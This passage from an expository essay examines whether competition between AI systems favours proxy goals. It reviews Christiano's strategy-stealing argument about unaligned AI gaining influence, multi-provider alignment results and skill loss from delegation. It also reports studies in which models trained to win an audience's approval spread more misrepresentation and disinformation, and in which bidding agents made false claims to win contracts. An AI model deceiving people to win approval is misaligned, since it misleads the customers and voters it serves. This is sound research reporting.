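The first term is the direct effect of A's change in behaviour. It is zero at $\tau = 0$, because A was already making its best choice and a small deviation from a smooth maximum barely changes A's payoff. The second term is the effect of B's response, and it is almost never exactly zero.

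In the example, suppose A's manager treats the unit cost as 39 instead of 40. If B did not respond, A's profit would fall by 0.25. Once B cuts its output slightly, A's profit is 6.4 higher than at the start.

If actors have different distortions and those with higher true payoffs become more common, the population cannot settle on undistorted objectives. When nearly everyone pursues the true payoff, an actor with a small distortion in the right direction would earn more and spread. Heifetz and colleagues prove this result for any selection dynamics that favour higher payoffs and meet some technical conditions.

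They also solve a game much like the one above, in which an overconfident firm behaves as though it received a small bonus for each unit it makes. The population converges on a bonus of

$$\tau^* = \frac{b^2 a}{4+2b-b^2},$$

where $a$ is the profit on the very first unit and $b$ measures how strongly each firm's output reduces the other's return. Here $a$ is 60, and as $b$ approaches 1 the bonus approaches 12. That is also the gap between the real cost of 40 and the 28 on which both managers act when owners choose the contracts. Selection can arrive at the same distortion without any owner having thought of it.

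### Which distortions survive

Rivals must be able to observe the distortion or infer it from behaviour. Their observation can be imperfect, since the result in the last example holds when each firm sees the other's objective with limited error. But in several related models, selection favours actors who maximise their true payoff if objectives are completely hidden.

The theorem also requires choices that can vary continuously, such as a quantity or a price, and an equilibrium that is not at the edge of the possible range. It does not cover the adoption game, where each firm either deploys a system or doesn't. There is also no gain if rivals would not respond. In the layoff model, for example, each firm's best rate of automation is the same whatever the others do, so a firm's visible commitment to automate more would not lead its rivals to automate less.

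Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that some amount of a given distortion, positive or negative, is useful, not that every proxy is. In the quantity game, a moderate interest in sales raises A's profit to 450, but a manager who cared only about sales revenue would reduce it to 311. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, Fershtman and Judd find that the useful distortion has the opposite sign. Owners then want their managers to keep sales low, because a high price encourages rivals to raise theirs.

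Chopin (2000), in *Executive compensation in oligopolies*, tested a model of this kind against managers' actual pay and could not confirm its predictions. Most firms in the study rewarded managers for higher profits, and the effects of profits and sales on pay varied widely between firms and industries.

The theorem applies to any delegate whose preferences differ from the owner's, so in principle it covers an AI system that optimises a proxy. Rivals might learn the system's objective by watching its behaviour, or because they use the same commercial product. A company that kept its instructions secret would lose the strategic advantage. The true payoff in these games is the owner's profit, which is itself a proxy for the interests of customers and citizens. A firm that distorts its objective to earn more might treat them better or worse.

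### Training language models to win an audience

A proxy can also shape an AI system directly, if developers train the system on whatever wins customers or votes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this in three simulated settings. A language model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, or social media posts from news articles. It wrote two versions of each, and GPT-4o-mini, playing 20 people with different personalities, said which version each person preferred and why.

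El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. The simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate whichever of two versions of a message most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what the audience members thought of both versions. They then used GPT-4o to check the models' messages about new products, candidates and events for false or harmful content.

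The table shows results for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience liked the trained model's messages no better than the original model's.

| Setting and model | Win rate against original | Kind of falsehood | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
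| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Both models also used more populist rhetoric in campaign statements and encouraged unsafe behaviour more often in social media posts.

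The relative increases sound more dramatic than the absolute ones. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts rose by 189%, but the checker still found none in more than 95% of the posts. The paper's abstract also pairs some gains with harms from different models or training methods, so its figures for sales and elections do not describe any single system.

### What a simulated audience can show

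El and Zou checked one of their sales-pitch results with real people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitch 56.2% of the time, close to the simulated audience's 55.9%, so the simulation predicted people's stated preferences well in this case.

But lies probably explain little of that preference, and seem instead to be a by-product of training for approval. Misrepresentation by the same model rose by only about 0.3 percentage points, less than the variation between repeated checks of the original model, so most of the preferred pitches must have won for other reasons, such as livelier writing.

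Some results changed when El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by biography. The trained models still won more often, and misrepresentation and populism again increased on average, but election disinformation did not increase and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. El and Zou compared the trained models with the original models, not with models trained on randomly chosen messages, so some of the change may come from the extra training itself.

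A second experiment, *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), let AI agents revise their own strategies. Pairs of agents bid for contracts in 50 scenarios, and a simulated client chose between them based only on what they said. Even before revising their strategies, and without permission to deceive, the six models made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round bids. When deception was allowed, one model, Qwen3-Max, raised its win rate from 12% to 56% after revising its instructions, and its bids contained more false claims. Ying and colleagues describe deception as evolutionarily stable, but each agent revised its strategy only once, so the experiment can't show where a population would settle.

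Neither experiment simulated what happens after a purchase or a hire, such as a customer returning a watch case that turns out not to be silicone, or a hired bidder failing to deliver. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrication. They also point out that people may increasingly leave their shopping to AI assistants, in which case sellers would be selling to language models much like the simulated customers.

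## When competition protects human goals

The language models in those experiments competed for the approval of an audience that could not check their claims. Competition may serve people better if they control most of the resources, or if they can choose between AI systems whose makers want different things. The strongest formal arguments against lock-in concern these two situations.

### Copying a rival's strategy

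In *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, the alignment researcher Jessica Taylor analysed games in which players compete for shares of a fixed total, such as all the world's land or computing power. The games are symmetric, so a player's result depends on which strategies are used, not on who uses them. Suppose that 1% of the players act together and the other 99% know their strategy. The majority can split into 99 groups, each the same size as the minority, and each group can use the minority's strategy, making any random choices independently. By symmetry, each of the 100 groups expects 1% of the total, so the majority expects 99%.

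In general, a majority made up of $(k-1)/k$ of the players, where $k$ is a whole number above 1, can expect at least that fraction of the total. Members of each group within the majority need to coordinate only as well as the rivals do, and the groups need not coordinate with one another.

The guarantee is weaker for majorities of other sizes. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that they can end up with less than their proportionate share. For example, suppose five players each hold a fifth of the total and pick red or blue. Those who pick the more common colour forfeit their fifths to those who pick the rarer one. Two allies who always pick different colours can limit the other three, who are 60% of the players, to half the total.

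Taylor's main worry was about what it means to copy a strategy. The right way to gain resources depends on one's circumstances, so a company without a harbour can't copy a rival that profits from owning one. It would have to copy the rival's method of turning circumstances into resources, and Taylor found it unclear how to infer that method from the rival's behaviour.

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) applies the argument to AI. Suppose that unaligned AI systems, which pursue goals people do not share, control 1% of the world's resources and people control the rest. If people can copy any strategy open to those systems, they should keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Christiano requires only that people gain flexible influence, which they can use once they have worked out what they want. Most ways of gaining resources seem to allow this. For example,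 an AI system that works for people can make the same investments as an unaligned one and pay the profits to them.

If the same were true of proxy-optimising systems, people could always keep enough resources to restore human review.

### Eleven ways this can fail

Christiano concedes that the assumption "isn't really true" but thinks it is close enough to reason from, and he lists eleven ways it might fail. In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden picked out the failures that favour some goals over others. The favoured goals are mostly simple or easy to check. The last column uses this grouping.

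| Failure | What goes wrong | Favours simple or easily checked goals |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | People can build capable AI systems but can't make them pursue what people want | Yes |
| Drifting values | Later generations want different things | No |
| Institutions | Effective institutions are easier to build around some goals than others | Yes |
| Human fragility | Rivals can threaten the people whom an aligned system must keep alive | Partly |
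| Manipulation | Rivals can change the wishes that an aligned system follows | Partly |
| Unequal persuasion | Some values are easier to argue for | Partly |
| Bargaining | A minority threatens destruction unless it gets more than its share | No |
| Recklessness | Some actors accept risks that others will not | No |
| Coordination | Actors with simple, explicit goals find it easier to join forces | Yes |
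| Simulations | People may have influence through simulated civilisations, with unclear effects | No |
| Other preferences | People also spend resources on things other than long-run influence | No |

Christiano considers alignment the most important of these. If developers could train AI systems to raise quarterly profit but not to look after customers, deploying a highly capable system would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted profit, and people with other goals could not get what they wanted by copying it.

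Christiano's entry on institutions comes closest to Clarke's question. In it he raises the possibility of a society that "optimizes generalizations of short-term metrics" because large groups of people work much more effectively that way. In 2019 he worried less about this than about AI alignment, because he thought institutions were weak without the people in them. A company with 10,000 staff may be cleverer than any one person, but it uses most of its influence to pay wages and dividends. This is less reassuring if AI systems replace the staff, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

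Christiano is fairly optimistic about coordination. People who disagree about their final goals can still work together and divide the proceeds, hold a lottery for control of them, or vote on how to use them. A large majority can also stop a minority instead of copying it.

A failure does more damage if its effect compounds. Suppose unaligned systems spend everything on gaining influence, while people spend a tenth of what they have. The systems' share of influence would rise from 1% to about 9%, but it need not rise further. A lasting difference in growth is more serious. Suppose, with invented figures, that resources devoted to easily measured goals grow by 10% a year and all other resources by 5%. The share devoted to measurable goals would then rise from 1% to half in about 99 years.

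The argument also assumes that people start with most of the resources. Rohin Shah wondered how that would come about, since he worried most about scenarios in which people fail to align AI systems and deploy them anyway. Christiano added in the comments that people may also fail by giving their resources to an unaligned AI system because it seems like a good idea at the time. Clarke's scenario is similar. Organisations hand decisions to AI systems, so the systems don't have to win any contest against people.

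The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued in a talk that the problem could remain even if alignment were solved and developers could give AI systems any values they liked. Values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might still lose out to the pursuit of growth and power for their own sake.

### Can an obedient system compete?

Wei Dai, also discussing Christiano's essay, objected that an AI system that respects its user's short-term preferences will also respect the user's mistakes, and so would lose to a system that plans for itself. Wei Dai compared the user to someone playing chess against a superhuman machine. The player may see that the machine is getting into better positions but have no good reply except to let another machine, one that plays only to win, choose every move.

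Christiano replied that the preferences he meant were broader than an order to start a car company, and more like an instruction to make money and keep the user in control of the company and its profits. A system with that instruction could plan as well as an unaligned one. If the user would agree, on reflection, that rivals were gathering more useful resources, the system would gather those resources too.

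Wei Dai suspected that Christiano relied on narrow preferences to argue that such systems are safe and on broad preferences to argue that they can compete. Christiano admitted that he had used the terms inconsistently in an earlier post but denied that this hid an important problem. They did not settle the matter.

Christiano's reply seems to answer the objection as far as competitiveness goes, but it makes the system harder to check. Managers can see whether profits rose this quarter much more easily than they can see whether a long series of decisions that none of them fully understands has left them in control. Developers would have to train AI systems for a goal that people cannot easily measure, which is the difficulty Christiano's original scenario started from.

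### Choosing between biased providers

Strategy-stealing requires at least some AI systems that do what their users want. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) ask whether competition could help even if no such system exists. In their example, a doctor consults medical AI systems that drug companies have built or sponsored. Every system prefers better treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drug. Since the companies' drugs differ, these biases can cancel out.

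In the version of the game with the fewest extra assumptions, each provider first commits to a model, which is a fixed rule for how its AI system converses. The user then works out how useful each model would be, talks to the best one, and acts. Every provider cares about what the user does, even if the user chose another provider's model.

Let $u$ be the user's payoff and $U_i$ the payoff of provider $i$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem requires weights $w_i$, none of them negative and together equal to 1, and a constant $c$, such that

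$$\left|\sum_i w_i U_i + c - u\right| \le \varepsilon$$

for every action the user might take and every state of the world. In other words, some weighted average of the providers' goals must come within $\varepsilon$ of the user's goal, apart from a constant. Mathematicians call the set of all such averages the convex hull. If the condition holds, then in every Nash equilibrium the user does at most $2\varepsilon$ worse than with a single, perfectly aligned provider.

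To see why, suppose the user were doing worse than that. Any provider could then win the user over by offering the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing so, so every provider likes the present outcome at least as much as the one the aligned model would bring. The present outcome must therefore score at least as high on any weighted average of the providers' goals. One of those averages almost matches the user's goal, so the user can't be much worse off than with the aligned model.

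### A worked example

In an invented example, a hospital manager cares equally about measured results, such as waiting times, and unmeasured ones, such as how kindly staff treat patients. Each is scored from 0 to 1. One AI provider weights measured and unmeasured results 90:10, and another weights them 10:90. Their average weighting is 50:50, the same as the manager's, so $\varepsilon$ is zero and the manager does as well as with a perfectly aligned provider.

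Now suppose the providers' weights are 90:10 and 70:30. Every average of these puts at least 70% of the weight on measured results. The closest to the manager's goal is 70:30, which can differ from it by 0.2, so the theorem guarantees only that the manager will come within 0.4 of the ideal. (The theorem also holds for weights that add up to less than 1, which brings this down to about 0.29.)

A weaker guarantee can lead to a worse result, though it doesn't always. Suppose the manager must choose between two plans and can't tell them apart without advice. Plan A scores 1 on measured results and 0 on unmeasured ones, while Plan B scores 0.6 and 0.7.

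| Weight on measured and unmeasured results | Value of Plan A | Value of Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Manager, 50:50 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Provider, 90:10 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| Provider, 70:30 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Provider, 10:90 | 0.10 | 0.69 |

The manager would prefer Plan B, but the 90:10 and 70:30 providers both prefer Plan A. They can't recommend Plan A every time, because the manager knows how each model behaves and would choose Plan B. But they can offer models whose advice is too vague to be useful. The manager then picks at random and gets 0.575 on average. Neither provider gains by giving clearer advice, and adding ten more providers with weights between theirs would not change the outcome.

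A 10:90 provider prefers Plan B, so it offers clear advice. The manager chooses its model and gets 0.65. The convex-hull condition is sufficient for a good outcome but not necessary. In this example, a 60:40 provider would also be enough because it slightly prefers Plan B, even though the condition still fails.

More competitors therefore help if they add different goals. Drug companies, for example, naturally favour different drugs. Providers are more likely to share a bias if they all depend on advertising revenue, or if they all train their models to win an audience's approval, as El and Zou did. The theorem then offers much less protection.

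### Evidence that biases cancel out

Collina and colleagues tested whether weighted combinations of imperfect AI systems come close to a target. They had a language model score 1,000 moral scenarios and used the scores to stand in for a person's judgements. The model then scored the scenarios again under 100 reworded versions of the prompt. The best weighted combination of the 100 versions had an error about 52% lower than the best single version. In a similar test against people's average ratings of films, the reduction was about 75%. The weights mattered in the film test, where simple averaging did worse than the best single version.

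Rewording a prompt is a favourable case because the errors it produces scatter around the target. But the results were similar when the researchers started from distinct characters, such as a utilitarian philosopher, a legal analyst or a fan of action films. In a test on real opinion surveys, combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers better than the best single model did. The tests support the convex-hull condition, but they can't show how rival companies would behave, because none of these systems was trying to influence anyone.

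The researchers also calculated equilibria for small games with up to six providers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider already made a significant difference.

If developers all aim at the user's goal and miss it by independent random errors, a simple average will eventually come close. With $A$ possible actions, $Y$ possible states and an acceptable chance of failure $\delta$, it is enough to have

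$$k > \frac{\ln(2AY/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

providers. For 10 actions, 10 states, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, that comes to 415. Well-chosen weights may need far fewer, but no number of providers will average out an error they all share.

Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume that providers play an equilibrium that is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user draws correct conclusions from everything the models reveal. The theorem also protects only the user's goal, which may itself be a proxy.

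### Users who want different things

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users with different goals. If providers can tailor their models to each user, a similar condition guarantees that every user does nearly as well as with an aligned model that has only the information the relevant providers share. Tailoring could make it easier for a single provider to exploit users one by one, but when several compete, a provider can win over a badly served user without changing what anyone else receives.

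The guarantee can fail when each provider must offer everyone the same model. In one of the paper's examples, each of two providers wants to inform one user but cares more about keeping the other user uninformed. Both users would see anything a provider revealed, so neither provider reveals anything, and both users get almost nothing of value.

Collina and colleagues also consider what happens when a new user arrives with goals that break the condition. The existing users keep their guarantee if the models are personalised, but if everyone shares one model, they can lose it even under a stricter condition that had protected them before.

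### Platforms that learn from their users

In these models, providers want to influence what people do. Platforms that only want to attract as many users as possible are safer when there is a single user. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) proves that two such platforms will give that user the best service any available algorithm can provide, because otherwise one could take the user from the other.

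With many users this breaks down, because a recommendation algorithm improves with data. Let $R_A(n)$ be the value a user gets from algorithm $A$ when $n$ people use it. If everyone is on platform 1, nobody gains by leaving alone as long as

$$R_1(N) \ge R_2(1),$$

where $N$ is the total number of users. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the established platform is worth 60 to each of its users. A newcomer's better algorithm would be worth 90 if everyone used it, but only 50 to someone who used it alone. Everyone stays, although all of them would gain by moving together.

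If no algorithm can offer a lone user a quality above 50, the established platform could let its quality fall to 50 before it risked losing anyone. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, equilibria exist at every quality level between the best that one user's data can support and the best that everyone's data can support. If one platform enters the market shortly before the other, all the users may join it, which can lead to the worst of these equilibria. The platforms' other sources of income could also lower quality, and concern for their reputation could raise it.

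Sharing data between platforms removes the newcomer's disadvantage but leads both platforms to experiment too little. An algorithm has to try uncertain options to learn which are good, and the users who receive them risk a bad result. Each user would rather join a platform that experiments less and learns from everyone else's experiments, so both platforms cut back to keep their users. In the main case that Jagadeesan and colleagues analyse, the result falls between the worst and best equilibria with separate data.

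Competition therefore guarantees users a minimum level of service, but the level could be far below what is possible. The platforms in this model can also observe everything users value, since the rewards they learn from are the rewards users receive. A real platform that learns from clicks or purchases could keep users above the minimum on those measures while neglecting other things they value.

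### How both kinds of result can be true

These results are compatible with the models in which competition favours proxies, because Taylor's theorem concerns shares of a fixed total, whereas the players' choices in a prisoner's dilemma change the total. In the earlier game between two firms, a firm whose rival delegates decisions to a proxy-optimising system can keep half of the combined profit by copying its rival, but that profit falls from 8 to 6. People could likewise keep 99% of the influence in a world that copying had made worse.

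The models also differ in how competitors win. In Braganza's model, survival depends on a score. In the game between a user and several providers, the user judges each model by everything the user cares about, including what nobody measures. If hospital managers could compare AI systems only by their effect on waiting times, the 10:90 provider could not prove that its advice was better, and even a manager with perfectly balanced goals would choose by waiting times. Competition can then improve the results people see while serving them badly in other ways.

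The convex-hull theorem assumes a fixed set of providers, but selection changes that set. The hospital manager has a full guarantee while the 90:10 and 10:90 providers are both in business. But if most hospitals buy whatever cuts waiting times, the 10:90 provider will lose contracts and may close or change its goals. If only the 90:10 and 70:30 providers remain, the theorem's condition no longer holds. To keep the guarantee, enough hospitals would have to recognise the value of what the 10:90 provider offers, and pay for it, while that provider is still in business.

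## What makes adoption costly to reverse

If hospitals let the 10:90 provider go out of business and later regretted it, replacing it might be easy, or it might be very expensive. It would be expensive if the hospitals' software, contracts and training had come to fit the surviving systems, or if few of their staff could still judge the quality of care without an AI score. The exit cost, which is an actor's cost of ending its reliance on AI systems and restoring the alternative, can therefore grow after adoption.

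### When popularity makes a technology better

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) presents the best-known model of how a market becomes locked in to one technology. In the model, two new technologies each improve as more people adopt them, for example because engineers learn from experience and users gain from having the same equipment as everyone else. People arrive one at a time in random order and keep whatever they choose. Half of them prefer technology A and half prefer B.

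The table gives invented values, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already adopted each technology.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| People who prefer A | $10 + n_A$ | $7 + n_B$ |
| People who prefer B | $7 + n_A$ | $10 + n_B$ |

At first, people follow their own preferences. But once A leads by more than 3, even those who prefer B get more from A. Every newcomer then chooses A, so its lead keeps growing.

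Until that happens, each new adopter is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by 1. One technology wins after an average of 16 adopters. If the first two adopters happen to prefer A, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, although the technologies themselves have not changed.

Reversing the outcome becomes more expensive with every adopter. A subsidy of just over 1 would persuade a newcomer who prefers B to choose it when A leads by 4, but the subsidy would have to exceed 47 if A led by 50. Arthur therefore concluded that ordinary taxes and subsidies may do little once a market has locked in.

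The result depends on a technology becoming more valuable as more people adopt it. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, gives hydroelectric power as a counterexample, because it becomes costlier as the best dam sites are taken. If each adopter lowered a technology's value by 1 instead of raising it, people who prefer A would choose B whenever A led by more than 3 adopters, and the two would share the market.

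Neither technology in the table is better for everyone, so settling on one of them does little overall harm. In another of Arthur's examples, everyone has the same preferences and the market still picks the worse technology. A is worth 10 to the first adopter and gains 1 for every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first person chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next, so nobody chooses B. If everyone had chosen B, it would have overtaken A after 30 adoptions. After 90, B would have been worth 31 to the next adopter, whereas A is worth 19 after the same number of adoptions.

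Arthur's general model of technology adoption can represent a choice between human review and proxy-optimising systems if human review starts with almost the whole market. Training courses, professional rules and courts all assume human review, so the advantages of being widely used slow the adoption of AI at first. They help AI only after competition or better performance has given it the lead, and they then make it harder to return to human review.

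### How often markets get stuck

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis think that costly mistakes of this kind are rare. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they point out that anyone who knows B will turn out better can make money by getting it started. Suppose someone owns B in Arthur's example, and payoffs change after every tenth adoption. The owner could persuade the first 30 people to choose B with just over 90 in subsidies, then charge the next 70 up to 840 in total before they would do better with A. The market stays with A only if somebody knows enough to see that B is better but fails to profit from it, while the adopters know little beyond their own immediate payoffs.

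Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history shapes many choices and that some of them look wrong in hindsight. But they count a choice as a market failure only if people could have known better and had a feasible way to do better. If the costs of switching would exceed the benefits, they regard keeping the earlier choice as efficient.

Critics have also weakened some famous examples of lock-in. The economic historian Paul David had argued that typists remain stuck with the QWERTY keyboard although the rival Dvorak layout is much faster. According to Puffert's encyclopedia article *Path Dependence*, Liebowitz and Margolis showed that this claim about speed rested on dubious experiments. They cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman estimates about 10%. The VHS video format beat Betamax because it offered longer recordings, which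 buyers turned out to want, and not because it was lucky against a better rival, as people often say.

Britain's coal wagons are a stronger case. The railways kept using small, outdated wagons until after the Second World War, although modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56%, according to research by Scott that Puffert describes. Collieries owned many of the wagons, and regulations required the railways to carry them or pay compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons disappeared only after the government nationalised the railways and the mines.

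In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) called part of the sceptics' reasoning circular. They infer from the absence of a profitable correction that nothing needs correcting, but a change can benefit everyone together without being profitable for any single firm to start. David also asked why the sceptics should not have to show that the losses are small, rather than others having to show that they are large. Foresight may also help less than Liebowitz and Margolis suppose, since Arthur found that expectations about what others will adopt can strengthen lock-in.

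This dispute is partly about the word "inefficient". People who regret a state but find it too hard to leave are locked in, whether or not an economist would call their position a market failure. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument is more useful for explaining what prevents lock-in, namely foresight and ownership. Both may be weak in the case of human review. Foresight is difficult when a proxy and the true goal rise together for years before they diverge. A company can sell an AI system below cost and recover the money later, but nobody owns human judgement in the same way, so nobody can expect to recover the cost of keeping it in use.

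### Skill that fades with delegation

People may also find a technology hard to give up because they have forgotten how to work without it. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, Huang and Vishnoi (2026) model one person who faces many similar tasks and delegates a share $p$ of them to an AI system. The person has skill $\theta$, between 0 and 1, and the AI has a fixed skill $\theta_a$. Work done with skill $\theta$ has an average error of $(1-\theta)^2$, which is zero when skill is perfect.

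Skill and delegation change at these rates:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt} = \theta(1-\theta)\left[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\right]$$

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\,p(1-p)\left[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\right]$$

In the equation for skill, $(1-p)(1-\theta)$ represents learning from tasks that the person does alone, and $\Delta p\,\theta$ represents forgetting through lack of practice, which is faster when $\Delta$ is larger. In the equation for delegation, delegation rises while the AI makes fewer errors than the person and falls while it makes more, and $\kappa$ determines how quickly. The factors $\theta(1-\theta)$ and $p(1-p)$ keep skill and delegation between 0 and 1.

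If the person always delegated the same share of tasks, skill would settle at

$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+\Delta p}.$$

With $\Delta = 2$, that is 0.8 for someone who delegates a ninth of the tasks, 0.5 if they delegate a third and 0.33 if they delegate half. The starting point makes no difference.

Once people in the model adjust their delegation to the results, someone who is better than the AI delegates less, gets more practice and improves further, while someone who is worse delegates more and falls further behind. The model therefore has two stable states, full skill with no delegation and no skill with full delegation.

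Between them lies a point where the person is exactly as good as the AI and learning exactly offsets forgetting:

$$\theta = \theta_a, \qquad p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-\theta_a+\Delta\theta_a}$$

With an AI skill of 0.5 and $\Delta = 2$, the model has a saddle point where the person has a skill of 0.5 and delegates a third of the tasks. Some paths lead into this point, while the paths on either side veer away. The paths that lead into it form the boundary curve between the two basins of attraction. People who delegate more than the curve's value at their level of skill eventually lose that skill, and people who delegate less eventually master the task.

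Small differences near the boundary can therefore have large effects. With $\kappa = 3$, Huang and Vishnoi's approximation puts the boundary at about 24% delegation for a person who starts with a skill of 0.4. Such a person ends up fully skilled if they delegate 20% of the tasks, but with no skill if they delegate 30%. At 30%, they would not see the decline coming from early results, because their skill rises from 0.40 to about 0.43 before it starts to fall, and they initially make fewer errors than they would without AI. Huang and Vishnoi prove that any such advantage is gone by the time the same person would have caught up with the AI by practising without it.

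### Why better AI makes skill easier to lose

If the AI's skill rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the saddle moves to a human skill of 0.8 and delegation of only 11% of tasks. With the weaker AI, a person with a skill of 0.6 who delegates 20% of tasks notices that unaided work is better, stops delegating and eventually reaches full skill. With the stronger AI, the same person eventually loses the skill completely.

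Better AI outperforms more people, so more of them increase their delegation. It is also harder to overtake, because reaching a skill of 0.8 takes much more practice than reaching 0.5. Both effects enlarge the low-skill basin. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, at every skill level, improving the AI can only lower the safe amount of delegation.

Losing a skill doesn't necessarily make the work worse. Once a person delegates everything, the average error is the AI's, which is 0.25 if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 0.04 if it is 0.8. If the AI were nearly perfect and always available, the lost skill would hardly matter.

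Proxy-optimising systems are a worse case because people may judge them by the proxy. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's variants, the person overestimates the AI's skill. Suppose a system's skill appears to be 0.8 when judged by the proxy but is only 0.3 at what people care about. People would delegate as though its skill were 0.8, so the low-skill basin would be as large as if it really were 0.8, but those who ended up there would have an average error of 0.49 instead of 0.04.

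In this model, anyone who stops delegating while they still have some skill eventually relearns the task, but this takes time and their work is poor meanwhile. According to the equation for skill, getting back to 0.5 without AI takes 2.1 units of time from a skill of 0.2, 3.1 from 0.1 and 5.6 from 0.01. Delay therefore makes adoption harder to reverse in this model, but doesn't lock it in permanently.

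Huang and Vishnoi also consider ways to prevent the loss. One is to make delegation less attractive. If each delegated task carried an extra penalty of 0.21, measured in the same units as errors, people would delegate to an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as readily as to one with a skill of 0.5. People could also learn by studying the AI's work. This raises the skill they keep under full delegation, but the low-skill state remains as long as forgetting continues.

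Huang and Vishnoi found the two stable states in every variant they tried, though for several they relied on simulations instead of proofs. They did not fit the model to data from real people, and the one worked example of how to do so uses made-up data.

### Doctors who had worked with AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known field evidence that experienced professionals lose skill. The researchers compared doctors' unaided work at four Polish colonoscopy centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI system that highlights possible growths on the screen. They could make this comparison because the centres used the system on only some days after introducing it.

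Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations. Afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of 648. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The difference remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

The study can't establish that AI caused the decline, because it did not include comparable doctors who never used the system. The centres also did far more examinations in the later period, 1,382 in all, so the doctors may have been tired or hurried. Detection was 25.3% even in the examinations that used AI, which is lower than the doctors had managed alone a few months earlier. That could reflect lost skill or another change, such as in the workload or the mix of patients.

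Such experienced doctors seem unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma in three months. They may instead have become less attentive when no system was prompting them, and their attention might return within weeks. The study did not reassess the doctors after a period without AI, so it does not provide the estimate that a model of exit costs would need most, which is how long recovery takes.

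### From one learner to a society

Huang and Vishnoi's model describes a single learner. A society of such learners who don't affect one another would have no tipping point of its own, because a whole society loses a skill only if one person's loss makes another's more likely. If 60% of people started in the high-skill basin, 60% would end up skilled, and a hospital that wanted to restore human review could hire some of them.

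Adoption could become hard to reverse in several ways. People who practise their skills while their rivals delegate to AI could lose their jobs. Learners need teachers, so a shortage of experts would slow everyone's learning. Experts also retire, and their successors begin with little skill, the level at which the model's boundary allows the least delegation. A model of society would need an equation for each of these effects.

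Huang and Vishnoi suggest giving people randomly chosen tasks to do without AI and using the results to estimate how fast they learn and forget. A model of lock-in would need such estimates for whole professions, along with estimates of how strongly people's choices affect one another.

Such effects can prevent anyone from going back alone. Puffert describes research by Cowan and Gunby on farmers who want to control pests with predatory insects instead of chemicals. Pesticide drifting from neighbouring fields kills the insects, so the method works only if all the farms in an area adopt it. Where there are many farms, persuading every farmer often costs too much.

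### Hila's sociotechnical lock-in

Hila uses the term "sociotechnical lock-in" for a state in which a whole population relies on AI without checking it. Careful users are drawn in because refusing the faster option puts them at a disadvantage once most people have taken it. Hila adapts a formula of Arthur's to describe what a user gains from a way of working, A, that $n_A$ people have adopted:

$$U_A(n_A) = \frac{P_A(n_A)}{C_A} + r\,n_A$$

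Here $P_A$ is the quality of the results, $C_A$ is the effort they take and $r$ is the gain from each additional person who works the same way. In Hila's model, unlike Arthur's, quality can fall as adoption spreads, because errors multiply and people lose the ability to spot them.

Hila doesn't draw this conclusion, but the formula implies that users keep gaining from wider adoption as long as each new adopter lowers quality by less than $r\,C_A$. In an invented example with $C_A = 2$ and $r = 0.05$, quality falls from 20 to 16 as the number of users grows from 100 to 200, but the value to each user rises from 15 to 18. Users would keep using the system even though the work had become worse for everyone who depended on it.

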